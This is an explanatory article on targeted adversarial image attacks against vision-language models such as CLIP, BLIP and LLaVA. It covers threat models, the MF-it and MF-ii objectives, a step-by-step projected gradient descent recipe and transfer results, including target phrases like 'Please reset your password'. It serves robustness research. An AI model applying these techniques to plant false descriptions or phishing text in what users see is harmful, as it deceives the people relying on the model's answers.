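# Testing the robustness of vision-language models such as CLIP and BLIP against targeted black-box attacks

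## Image-text models, adversarial images and threat models

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image, usually with some text, and returns either text or a score for how well the image and text match. Such models caption photographs, search picture collections and answer questions about images. Two influential early ones are CLIP, from OpenAI (2021), and BLIP, from Salesforce Research (2022), and many later assistants that accept images contain parts of them or of closely related models. An adversarial image is one that someone has altered, within a set limit, to make a model err. The alteration can be too faint for a person to notice and still make the model give a false description. In a targeted attack the attacker chooses the false description in advance, and in a black-box attack the attacker works without seeing the model's internals. Robustness is how well a model's answers withstand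 such attacks.

### How CLIP matches images with texts

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into an embedding (a list of numbers) and a text encoder that turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. They had first tried training a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but this scaled badly, so they switched to the easier task of matching each image in a set with its text.

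One training step goes like this. Take a batch of $N$ image-text pairs, encode every image and every text, and scale each embedding to length 1. Then multiply every image embedding with every text embedding (the inner product). For vectors of length 1 this gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they stand at right angles. The result is an $N \times N$ grid of similarities $s_{ij}$, and only the $N$ entries on its diagonal belong to true pairs. Training raises the diagonal and lowers the rest by minimising

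$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i}\left[\log\frac{e^{\kappa s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{\kappa s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{\kappa s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{\kappa s_{ji}}}\right]$$

where $\kappa$ is a scale factor that training also adjusts. The first term grows when an image's own text fails to stand out among all the texts in the batch, and the second when a text's own image fails to stand out among the images. With a batch of three pictures, say a dog, a bridge and a birthday cake, there are three similarities to raise and six to lower. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each step had over a billion wrong pairings to push apart.

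After this training, matching texts and images have embeddings that are close together, so the model can classify images by distance. To sort photographs into dogs and cats, the model embeds a phrase for each class and picks the one nearer to each photograph. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, this method matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, an older classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images ResNet-50 was trained on.

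CLIP's training loss has no term that requires two pictures differing by a few colour levels to have similar embeddings. It is computed on pictures as they occur on the web, and the only variation Radford and colleagues added in training was random cropping. An attacker can therefore look for a tiny change to a photograph of a dog that moves its embedding close to that of "a birthday cake".

### From a score to a sentence

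CLIP can rank texts it is given but cannot write them, so a targeted attack on it means making a false text rank first. BLIP can also write captions. In *BLIP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) built one model that works in three modes, each with its own training objective. The first matches images with texts as CLIP does, using a separate encoder for each. In the second, the text network also uses the image features and gives a yes-or-no judgement on whether the text fits the image. The third also uses the image features, but generates a description one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

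BLIP's developers then used the model to improve its own training data. Text from the web is often a poor description of the image it accompanies. One photograph, for example, came with the words "from bridge near my house". A copy of the model, fine-tuned to write captions, generated "a flock of birds flying over a lake at sunset" for the same photograph. A second copy, fine-tuned as a filter, removed texts that did not match their images, whether people or the captioner had written them. The developers then trained a new model on the remaining data.

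The next generation of models attached an image encoder to a large language model, the kind of system behind text chatbots. Because training both from scratch is expensive, *BLIP-2* (Li, Li et al., 2023) left an existing encoder and an existing language model unchanged ("frozen") and trained only a small bridge between them. The encoder was either CLIP's own or a related one called EVA-CLIP. The bridge, called the Q-Former, has 188 million parameters and reduces the encoder's output to 32 vectors of 768 numbers each. For the larger CLIP encoder, this reduces 263,168 numbers to 24,576. One more layer converts the 32 vectors to the format in which the language model receives words, and they are placed before the user's text. The language model then generates text from this combined input as it would from words alone.

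LLaVA, a model from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Microsoft Research and Columbia University, uses a simpler connection between the image encoder and the language model. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) multiplied the output $Z$ of a CLIP encoder by a single trained matrix, $H = W \cdot Z$, and passed the result to the language model Vicuna. They trained the matrix and later the language model, but kept the encoder frozen throughout. In *MiniGPT-4*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) reused the encoder and Q-Former of BLIP-2 and added one linear layer to connect them to Vicuna. The first and longer stage of MiniGPT-4's training took about ten hours on four graphics processors.

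In all three designs, the language model never receives the image's pixels. It describes the image using only the numbers that the bridge passes on, the user's question and its own general knowledge. If an altered photograph of a dog yields roughly the same numbers as a birthday cake, the language model has no second source with which to correct the mistake, so even a more fluent model will describe a cake. An attack that works on the encoder can still fail against the whole system, because the bridge passes on only part of the encoder's output, and an alteration that moves CLIP's overall embedding may leave the parts that the bridge uses almost unchanged.

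Freezing the encoder also affects security. LLaVA uses the published CLIP encoder with its weights unchanged, so anyone can download and study it. MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2 can share all their visual components, so an attack that fools both is closer to evidence of one weakness than of two. Later models use different components but keep the same overall design. *VIB-Probe* (2026) lists LLaVA-1.5 and 1.6 as still using a CLIP encoder, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL as using a customised encoder from the related SigLIP family.

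### Adversarial images and the budget ε

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), a study of image classifiers, introduced the term "adversarial examples". It showed that an imperceptible, non-random change to a test image could arbitrarily change a network's prediction. Images altered to fool one network also tended to fool others, including networks with different numbers of layers and networks trained on different images, which made black-box attacks conceivable.

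The change to the image has to be non-random, as a simplified example shows. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the input size of many of these models, has three colour values per pixel. That makes 150,528 values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Suppose that a network only computed a weighted sum of these values, with weights of equal size $w$, some positive and some negative. An attacker who raises every value with a positive weight by 8, and lowers every other value by 8, shifts the sum by 8 × 150,528 × $w$, about 1.2 million $w$. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels itself out, and typically shifts the sum by 8 × √150,528 × $w$, about 3,100 $w$. The planned change therefore shifts the sum about 388 times as far, without moving any single value further. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that real networks, though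 much more complex than one weighted sum, behave linearly enough for this to be the main cause of their vulnerability to adversarial images.

A limit on the alteration keeps the exercise meaningful, since anyone can make a model describe a cake by pasting a cake over the dog. The usual limit is the ℓ∞ budget, written ε:

$$\|x_{\text{adv}} - x_{\text{clean}}\|_\infty = \max_i |x_{\text{adv},i} - x_{\text{clean},i}| \le \varepsilon$$

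An attacker may change all 150,528 colour values, but none may differ from the original by more than ε. With ε = 8, each value can change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, about 3% of the range. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) use this limit by default in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, the study that set the pattern for targeted black-box tests of VLMs. When they tried ε values of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 64 on one model, larger values degraded the image more and more, while the gain in targeted answers levelled off.

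Other groups allow ε = 16, which lets each pixel value change twice as much as ε = 8, so success rates at the two limits are not comparable. People may still notice the changes at either limit. A change of ±8 is easier to spot in a clear sky than in gravel.

Even under the smaller budget, each value away from the ends of the scale has 17 permitted settings, and the number of permitted pictures has about 185,000 digits, so nobody can check them all. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) define robustness by the worst picture within the budget, but concede that one can usually only approximate it. So although a successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, a failed one may only mean that the search was poor.

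Carlini and colleagues call the ℓ∞ limit and similar limits "highly limited" as a model of real threats, because a real attacker has no reason to keep changes within ε. They still defend the limit on practical grounds, because it is exact and because a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. However, a model that passes the test at ε = 8 may still fail against a sticker, a crop or a change of lighting.

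### Threat models

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, wants and can change. Carlini and colleagues point out that without one, the claim that a system is robust is either untestable or trivially false, since some sufficiently powerful attacker will always succeed. Their scheme dates from when most victim models were classifiers with a fixed list of labels, and Zhao and colleagues adapted it to models that generate text. They write the victim model as a function $p_\theta(x; c_{\text{in}}) \mapsto c_{\text{out}}$, where $x$ is the image, $c_{\text{in}}$ is the input text (a question, or nothing for plain captioning), $c_{\text{out}}$ is the output text, and $\theta$ is the model's weights.

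*Knowledge* is what the attacker can find out about $p_\theta$. It ranges from the complete weights down to nothing, and the level decides which methods are open:

| Access to the victim | What the attacker obtains | What the attacker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (white-box) | Architecture, parameters and gradients | Calculate directly in which direction to change each colour value |
| Output scores | A number, such as a confidence or a similarity, for each trial image | Keep the changes that raise the score |
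| Text only | The written answer to each trial image | Convert each answer to a number, such as its similarity to the target text, and proceed as above |
| No queries at all | Nothing before the finished image goes in | Prepare the image on other models and hope that it carries over |

In the two middle rows, the attacker can use a query attack, which submits trial images to the victim model and uses its answers to improve the next one. In the last row, the attacker can only use a transfer attack, which prepares the image on surrogates (models with open weights) and shows it to the victim without any trial queries. The two attacks combine well, since a transferred image can serve as the starting point for queries.

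"Black-box" can mean any of the last three rows, depending on the paper. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026) uses the term for attackers who get confidence scores or predicted labels. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026), a "strict" black-box attacker gets no output. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) uses "no-box" for attackers without knowledge or direct access, and "grey-box" for those with partial knowledge. Partial knowledge is common with VLMs because of their frozen parts. For example, the attacker in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) has full access to the vision encoder, on the grounds that many competitive models are open.

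Generated text makes the most difference to the *goal*. A classifier's output either equals the target label or doesn't, but a sentence can be close to the target or partly match it. Zhao and colleagues therefore call an attack targeted if it makes $c_{\text{out}}$ match a chosen text $c_{\text{tar}}$ according to a measure of text similarity, and untargeted if any wrong caption or answer is enough.

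*Capability* is what the attacker may alter. Zhao and colleagues let the attacker alter only the image, within ε. The surrogate-bias study also allows a change to one token of the text. Both assume that the attacker's file reaches the model unchanged, which is plausible for an upload to a website but much less so for an object in front of a camera. The full threat model of Zhao and colleagues is a black-box attacker with a chosen target text, a small ε and no control over the user's question, which they call the most realistic and challenging setting.

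### One picture, two failures

One of their examples shows the difference between untargeted and targeted attacks. The clean picture is an armchair in the shape of an avocado, and BLIP-2 correctly captions it as a stuffed chair in that shape. The attacker's target text is "a hand drawn sketch of a Porsche 911". BLIP-2 captioned the altered picture "a pencil drawing of sports car is shown", which is close enough to the target to count as a targeted success. If it had instead returned "a bowl of salad on a table", the attack would have succeeded only as an untargeted one, because the caption would be false but would not match the target text.

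An untargeted attack makes the model unreliable, which a user may well notice. A targeted attack lets the attacker choose what the user reads, but it is harder to carry out because only a narrow range of errors achieves the attacker's goal, while almost any error is enough for an untargeted attack.

The Porsche answer also shows why scoring needs care. It contains neither "Porsche" nor "911" nor "sketch", and a literal search for those words would record a miss. Three measures are in common use:

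- The **CLIP score** is the similarity of two embeddings under a CLIP encoder, here usually between the victim's answer and the target text.
- The **attack success rate (ASR)** is the share of attacked images that meet a study's own criterion of success.
- The **keyword matching rate (KMR)** is the share of answers that mention a set number or fraction of keywords which describe the target.

In the tests of Zhao and colleagues, answers to unaltered pictures had CLIP scores between about 0.39 and 0.46 against unrelated target texts, so an attack's effect is the rise above that baseline rather than above zero.

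ASR depends heavily on what counts as a success. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had the victim model caption both the altered image and the target image, had a language model rate how similar the two captions were, and counted any rating above 0.3 as a success. They also introduced KMR as a more objective measure to use alongside ASR. They labelled each target image by hand with several keywords ("kid, eating, cake") and reported how often answers matched at least one keyword, more than half of them, or all. With three keywords per image, as in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025), these thresholds are one, two and three matches.

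*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) treats KMR as a check that needs no judge model, though Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide whether a keyword matched and reviewed a fifth of its decisions by hand. Both measures are still in use. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports them for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

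### Kinds of study

A success rate is meaningful only alongside its threat model, and different experimental designs fix different parts of that model. Full-access experiments assume the strongest attacker. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) says they are usually meant to show the upper bound of a system's vulnerability. That is right in comparison with weaker attackers, but each experiment runs one particular search, and a better search may find more vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues add that robustness against a full-access attacker implies robustness against a black-box attacker, but not the reverse.

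The attacker's goal also affects what a test shows. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tests versions of LLaVA whose encoders were trained with adversarial images. One part of the paper uses untargeted attacks with full access to the model. A model that keeps answering correctly under these attacks has also resisted every false answer that an equally strong attacker might have chosen. If the model errs, however, the result doesn't show whether the attacker could have chosen which wrong answer it gave.

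Laboratory work can't settle how closely any of these attackers resembles a real one. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) observes that research often treats an attacker's knowledge and capability as either present or absent.

| Kind of study | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Full-access experiment | Does a small alteration exist that makes this model give the chosen answer? |
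| Transfer test | Does an image prepared on open models also work on a model that the attacker never tried? |
| Query test | How much do the victim's own answers help the attacker, and how many trial images does that take? |
| Test of a commercial service | Did the attack work on this product, in the version on offer at the time? |
| Audit of the measures | Would human readers, or another definition of success, give the same rate? |
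| Test of a defended model | How much protection remains when the attacker knows the defence? |
| Trial in a high-risk system | Does a false description change what a vehicle, a robot or a clinician does? |
| Field observation | Do real attackers use such images, and what access do they have? |

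## Experiments with full access to the encoder: how a targeted image is made

An attacker who wants a model to describe a photograph of a dog as a birthday cake can use a downloaded copy of CLIP to alter the photograph, maximising the similarity between its embedding and the embedding of something that represents the cake. Zhao and colleagues tried representing the cake with the target sentence itself and with a picture of what the sentence describes.

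### A sentence or a picture as the target

The first objective, matching image-text features (MF-it), uses the sentence:

$$\underset{\|x_{\text{clean}} - x_{\text{adv}}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}{\arg\max}\; f_\phi(x_{\text{adv}})^\top g_\psi(c_{\text{tar}})$$

Here $f_\phi$ is the image encoder with weights $\phi$, and $g_\psi$ is the text encoder with weights $\psi$. As before, $x_{\text{clean}}$ and $x_{\text{adv}}$ are the original and the altered photograph, and $c_{\text{tar}}$ is the target text. The symbol $\top$ marks the inner product, which CLIP's training also uses to measure similarity. The formula defines $x_{\text{adv}}$ as the picture within ε of the original whose embedding is closest to that of the text. Finding this picture is like training CLIP, except that the pixels change instead of the weights.

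The second objective, matching image-image features (MF-ii), replaces the sentence with a picture:

$$\underset{\|x_{\text{clean}} - x_{\text{adv}}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}{\arg\max}\; f_\phi(x_{\text{adv}})^\top f_\phi(h_\xi(c_{\text{tar}}))$$

Here $h_\xi$ is a text-to-image generator with weights $\xi$. Zhao and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, an open generator. The attacker types "a birthday cake", gets a picture of one, encodes it once, and then moves the dog photograph's embedding towards the cake picture's embedding. The attacker needs full access only to the image encoder. The generator can be a closed commercial service because the attack uses its picture, not its gradients. Real photographs of the target worked about as well as generated ones.

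MF-ii uses a picture instead of matching the target sentence directly because earlier research suggested that models like CLIP treat a sentence much like an unordered bag of words. In that case, "a dog on a cake" and "a cake on a dog" would have nearly the same embedding, whereas a picture shows which is on top. The picture also contains details that the attacker never asked for, such as the colour of the tablecloth, and MF-ii tries to match those as well.

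### Projected gradient descent

Both objectives leave the attacker with far too many permitted pictures to try. Zhao and colleagues searched among them with projected gradient descent (PGD), a method that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, had put forward as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. The name comes from the usual task of lowering a loss. Here the attacker climbs towards higher similarity, which is the same procedure with the sign reversed. It goes as follows:

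1. Encode the target once and scale its embedding to length 1. Set the alteration Δ to zero.
2. Add Δ to the photograph, encode the sum, scale that embedding to length 1, and compute its similarity to the target.
3. Work backwards through the encoder to get the gradient. For each of the 150,528 colour values, the gradient gives the rate at which the similarity rises when that value goes up.
4. Keep only the sign of each entry. Raise every value with a positive entry by one colour level, and lower every value with a negative entry by one.
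5. Clip the result. An entry of Δ that has passed +8 or −8 goes back to that limit, and a colour value below 0 or above 255 goes back into the range.
6. Return to step 2, and stop after 100 rounds.

Steps 3 to 5 fit into one line, with $s$ for the similarity and $\alpha$ for the step size (1 in this study), leaving out the clipping to the range of colours:

$$\Delta_{t+1} = \text{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\Delta_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_{\Delta}\, s(x_{\text{clean}} + \Delta_t)\big)\Big)$$

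The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, not its size, because the ℓ∞ budget limits each colour value separately. Each value can change by up to 8 levels however much the others change, so even a value with a very weak influence on the similarity is worth changing.

For example, a value that starts at 120 and has a positive gradient reaches 128 after eight rounds and then stays there, because the clipping undoes every further step. If the gradient turns negative in round 30, the value starts to fall and can reach 112, the other end of its range, by round 45. The alteration can therefore reach its maximum size by round 8, and the attack uses the other 92 rounds to revise which values to raise and which to lower.

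The whole procedure took an average of 0.59 seconds per image for one version of CLIP on a single data-centre graphics processor. Zhao and colleagues saved the results as PNG files, which preserve colour values exactly. A site that compresses uploads to JPEG would distort the alteration, and these experiments did not test that effect.

### A linear example and its limits

PGD repeats its step because the gradient changes as the picture changes. If the similarity were a weighted sum of the colour values, the gradient would be the same for every picture, and one sign step of size ε would give the best permitted picture. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this single step as an attack, the fast gradient sign method, and showed that it is exact for a simple linear classifier.

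The earlier comparison of planned and random changes can now be put in units of similarity. Suppose that a small alteration $\delta$ changes the similarity by $w \cdot \delta$, and that every weight in $w$ has size 0.0001. Many implementations divide colour values by 255 first, so that a budget of 8 levels becomes ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. If every entry of $\delta$ has size ε and the same sign as its weight, the similarity rises by

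$$150{,}528 \times 0.0001 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.47.$$

With random signs, the typical change is

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.0001 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.001,$$

as likely downwards as upwards. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general form of the aligned shift, $\varepsilon m n$, for $n$ values with an average weight of size $m$, so it grows in proportion to the number of values.

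A real encoder can't follow this rule for large alterations. Doubling the budget to 16 levels would double the shift to 0.94 and raise a photograph's similarity from 0.142 to 1.09, but a cosine can't exceed 1. Mądry and colleagues saw small classifiers of handwritten digits and thumbnail photographs depart from the rule. The larger the alterations they allowed, the less the successful ones resembled the gradient at the original picture, and some pointed partly against it.

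*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) claims to falsify the assumption behind the linear explanation. The networks it studies are made of many linear pieces, and its method finds the joints between them along a straight line from a given picture. The original and adversarial pictures lay on different pieces, and the line in the gradient-sign direction crossed markedly more joints than lines in random directions.

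That rules out strict linearity. But the number of joints doesn't show how sharply the slope changes at each one, so the function could still be roughly linear. The result is compatible with the idea that many small coordinated changes add up, but it makes the idea that an attacker can calculate them all from one gradient much less plausible. Neither study tested CLIP.

To see how good PGD's final pictures are, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five pictures. The end points lay far apart, yet their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that other gradient-based attacks won't do much better, but conceded that isolated better solutions may exist. Their attacks only had to cause some error in a small classifier, so it's not obvious that the conjecture also holds for attacks that aim for a chosen sentence.

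### Scores on the attacker's own encoder

In their test with full access, Zhao and colleagues gave each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs a random target caption from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. They set ε to 8 and then measured each picture's similarity to its target caption, using the same model they had used to prepare the attack.

| Model | Unaltered photograph | Generated picture of the target | Photograph after MF-ii | Photograph after MF-it |
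|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 0.142 | 0.313 | 0.302 | 0.570 |
| CLIP (RN50) | 0.094 | 0.261 | 0.239 | 0.576 |
| BLIP | 0.138 | 0.286 | 0.277 | 0.679 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.037 | 0.302 | 0.294 | 0.502 |
| ALBEF | 0.063 | 0.098 | 0.091 | 0.451 |

The first two rows are versions of CLIP with different kinds of image network, and ALBEF is an earlier image-text model from some of BLIP's developers. In the ViT-B/32 row, MF-ii raised an unrelated photograph's score from 0.142 to 0.302, 94% of the way to the score of a picture that shows the target. The figure for BLIP is also 94%. The attack does not seem to work by painting a very faint cake over the dog. Zhao and colleagues took alterations that had fooled a captioning model, amplified them tenfold and captioned them, and found no trace of the target.

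MF-it scored much higher still, at 0.570, which is 1.8 times the score of the generated picture. For BLIP the ratio is 2.4. The rise of 0.428 for ViT-B/32 is close to the 0.47 in the linear example, but this is not evidence of linearity, because the weight of 0.0001 in that example was only an illustration.

It is suspicious when a photograph of a dog matches "a birthday cake" better than a picture of a birthday cake does. If the score measured only how much cake a picture shows, the generated picture of a cake should be near the top of the scale. The extra 0.257 must come from patterns that this encoder responds to as if they were cake but that pictures of cake don't contain. ALBEF is the extreme case, because it hardly separated the right pictures from the wrong ones (0.098 against 0.063), yet MF-it still reached 0.451. The likely explanation is overfitting, meaning that the attack has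 exploited peculiarities of one encoder. A second encoder, trained separately, also has to recognise real cakes but may not share those peculiarities.

MF-ii's natural-looking score doesn't rule out the same problem. As the altered photograph's embedding approaches that of the generated picture, its similarity to the text must approach that picture's 0.313. The score of 0.302 therefore measures how close the attack came to its target embedding. The pixel patterns that produced it may still be as specific to the encoder as those of MF-it.

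All the scores in the table come from the attacker's own copy of the model. They are good evidence of a weakness in that encoder, and so in any product that uses it unchanged. They don't show whether a different encoder would give the same picture a high score, or whether a language model connected to it would write the target sentence. On other models, MF-it did worse than MF-ii, and this reversal led Zhao and colleagues to suspect overfitting.

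### The gap between images and texts

MF-it has so much room to raise the similarity above 0.313 because CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions, a separation known as the modality gap. *Mind the Gap* (2022) reports a distance of 0.82 between the centres of the two sets of embeddings, where each embedding has length 1. Two vectors of length 1 with similarity $s$ have a squared distance of $2 - 2s$. Averaged over all matching pairs, the squared distance can't be smaller than that between the two centres, which is 0.82², or about 0.67. The average similarity of matching pairs therefore can't exceed 1 − 0.67/2, or about 0.66. In practice, well-matched pairs score only about 0.3.

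That cap applies to the average over ordinary pairs, but an altered photograph's embedding can lie outside the region occupied by those of ordinary photographs. MF-it targets an embedding in the text region, so increasing the similarity to it moves the photograph's embedding out of the image region and towards the text region. With MF-ii, the target is the embedding of a picture, so the photograph's embedding ends up among those of other pictures.

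*Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea by making single pictures that match many texts at once. The target texts were the titles of ten famous paintings. Each real painting scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with its own title. A picture optimised from random noise, with no limit on the perturbation, scored at least 0.54 with all ten titles, so a search for any of them would rank it above the real painting. A version that started from an existing picture, with the perturbation limited to ε = 15, scored between 0.45 and 0.49.

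Pictures of the second kind still look like the originals to a person, apart from some visible artefacts, but the encoder similarity between one of them and its original was only 0.29. Budgets of 10 or less gave poor results, which suggests that matching ten texts at once is harder than matching the single caption that MF-it targets at ε = 8.

Freiberger and colleagues then narrowed the gap by shifting the image and text embeddings towards each other, each by a quarter of the distance between their centres. A picture they had made with PGD for 25 ImageNet classes outscored 99.76% of the real photographs in those classes before the shift and 1.92% after it. Part of that drop may have occurred because the encoder had changed since they made the picture. A new picture optimised against the shifted model gives a fairer comparison, and it still outscored 44.64% of the photographs. The gap therefore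 seems to explain much of the weakness, but not all of it.

Researchers disagree about what causes the gap, although the attacker only needs it to exist. *Mind the Gap* traces it to the two encoders' random starting weights and to a training loss that fails to close it afterwards. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes it to using that loss in a high-dimensional space. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reports, in its literature review, an experiment that rules out the starting weights as the cause.

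### Smaller budgets and exact sentences

Zhao and colleagues' study of budgets is much weaker evidence than their table because it uses one target, a tropical fish in an aquarium, and one victim, UniDiffuser, which converts images to text and text to images. They measured the damage to the picture with LPIPS, a distance that a neural network computes to approximate human judgement, where 0 means the images are identical.

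| ε (colour levels) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS distance from the original | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.054 | 0.116 | 0.158 |

Going from 4 levels to 8 nearly triples the distance, and going from 8 to 16 doubles it. Since the captions levelled off while the damage grew, Zhao and colleagues chose 8 as a compromise. The distances come from one example, so there is no success rate to go with them. Because the study attacked UniDiffuser through its answers, it also doesn't give the budget at which an encoder's own scores would level off.

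Better evidence on small budgets comes from Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*. Their concern was a malicious third party who publishes an altered picture, which an honest user then shows to an assistant. They attacked OpenFlamingo, a model of 9 billion parameters with a CLIP encoder, and they assumed access to all of it, including the language model. That allowed them to skip embeddings as a target and optimise the words directly:

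$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; -\sum_{l=1}^{m} \log p(\hat{y}_l \mid \hat{y}_{<l},\, z,\, q + \delta)$$

Here $q$ is the picture, $z$ the prompt, and $\hat{y}_1$ to $\hat{y}_m$ are the tokens of the target sentence. The sum is small when the model gives a high probability to each token of the target, given the tokens before it. They counted an attack as successful only if the output contained the exact target sentence, a far stricter test than a similarity score. These are their rates for COCO photographs after 500 rounds of APGD, a refined form of PGD:

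| Target sentence | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| "Please reset your password" | 51.66% | 100% |
| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" | 4.00% | 83.80% |

A budget of 1/255 allows a change of one colour level, the smallest that an ordinary image file can store. Even this was enough to make the model produce the chosen four-word sentence about half the time. The eight-word sentence was much harder, as one would expect when every token has to be correct.

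Targeted attacks needed many rounds. On 100 photographs at ε = 1/255, none succeeded after 1 or 10 rounds, but 12% succeeded after 100, 56% after 500 and 83% after 5,000. Untargeted attacks needed far fewer, and ten rounds roughly halved the captions' agreement with human ones. The targeted results are the most direct evidence here against relying on one linear step, because the first round was such a step, at the full size of the budget, and it never produced the target.

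The success rate was still rising at 5,000 rounds, so the figures after 500 understate what this attacker could do. Schlarmann and Hein stopped there for lack of computing power. The 100 rounds used by Zhao and colleagues may also have been too few. In some of their failures, the answer mixed the original scene with the target, which more rounds at the same ε could fix.

OpenFlamingo also accepts captioned example pictures before the one it has to describe. Four unaltered examples gave no protection, and the password sentence still appeared in 53.20% of cases at 1/255. When the attacker could alter the examples too, the rate rose to 86.00%.

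These results depend on more access than MF-it or MF-ii need. Schlarmann and Hein knew the language model's weights and the exact prompt, and they optimised each picture for that prompt, so the rates don't measure how often a differently worded question would still produce the target. OpenFlamingo is now an old model, but its kind of encoder is still vulnerable. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* gives examples of false captions that untargeted attacks at 4/255 and 8/255 produced from LLaVA with the standard CLIP encoder.

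## Transfer tests on open models

Transfer tests check whether an image that fools the attacker's own copy of CLIP also fools other models. The image is a danger to users of those models only if it does.

Early work on attacking image-text models was mostly untargeted. *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2022), by Zhang, Yi and Sang, introduced Co-Attack, which alters a picture and its caption together because separate alterations can work against each other. In 2023, Lu, Wang and colleagues found that such pictures lost much of their effect on models other than the surrogate. Their *Set-level Guidance Attack* therefore optimizes each picture against several captions and several rescaled copies of the image, so that the attack depends less on how one encoder represents one pair. Both attacks try to break the match between a picture and its own caption.

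### Six victims and one kind of target

Zhao and colleagues tested transfer using ImageNet validation photographs, random MS-COCO captions as target sentences and ε = 8, as in their full-access test. Victim models that need a question all received the same one. The table gives CLIP scores averaged over several text encoders. Drawing targets at random prevents researchers from choosing easy ones, but the averages are a poor guide to results for targets close to the original, such as one road sign in place of another.

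| Victim | How it reads a picture | Unaltered | MF-it | MF-ii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | Its own encoder | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 |
| UniDiffuser | CLIP ViT-B/32 and an image compressor | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 |
| MiniGPT-4 | BLIP-2's encoder and Q-Former | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 |
| BLIP-2 | A frozen encoder of the CLIP type and the Q-Former | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 |
| Img2Prompt | Captions that BLIP writes for a language model | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 |
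| LLaVA | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 |

MF-ii, which matches the embedding of a target picture, raised the scores of BLIP and UniDiffuser by about 0.30 and those of BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 by about 0.10. Img2Prompt and LLaVA rose by 0.015 and 0.012, so transfer alone hardly moved them. (Zhao and colleagues got further by adding queries to the victim.)

The average rise of 0.10 for MiniGPT-4 could mean that every answer moved slightly towards its target, or that a third of the answers moved as far as BLIP's typically did while the rest stayed where they were. These two cases pose very different risks for a user, but the average doesn't show which one occurred.

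MF-it, which matches the target sentence directly, had the highest scores on the attacker's own encoder. In the transfer tests, UniDiffuser's score was the only one it raised by more than 0.04. The published MF-it rows for BLIP and BLIP-2 are identical, which looks like a copying error, so at least one of them is doubtful. MF-ii also did better than MF-it on the other four victim models, so the overall reversal doesn't depend on those two rows.

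### Whether a shared encoder explains the pattern

Perhaps the attack works when the victim and the surrogate have the same encoder, but we can't check this because Zhao and colleagues don't say which surrogate produced each row. Their slides give CLIP ViT-B/32 as an example, but they also used BLIP and BLIP-2 to prepare images for their full-access test. The high score for BLIP could therefore come from transfer between separately trained encoders or from an attack on BLIP's own encoder.

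Some of the other rows support the guess. UniDiffuser encodes images partly with ViT-B/32, and it is the only victim on which MF-it worked, which is expected if MF-it exploits the quirks of that encoder. BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 can share all their visual components, and their scores rose by similar amounts. MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA both use Vicuna as their language model, yet MiniGPT-4's score rose almost nine times as much, so the visual components are a more likely cause of the difference than the language model.

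The LLaVA results show that knowing a model uses CLIP is not enough to predict whether an attack will transfer to it. LLaVA's encoder, ViT-L/14, was trained on the same data and with the same loss as ViT-B/32, but it is a larger network and divides the image into 14×14-pixel patches instead of 32×32. If the surrogate was ViT-B/32, these similarities gave the attacker almost no advantage.

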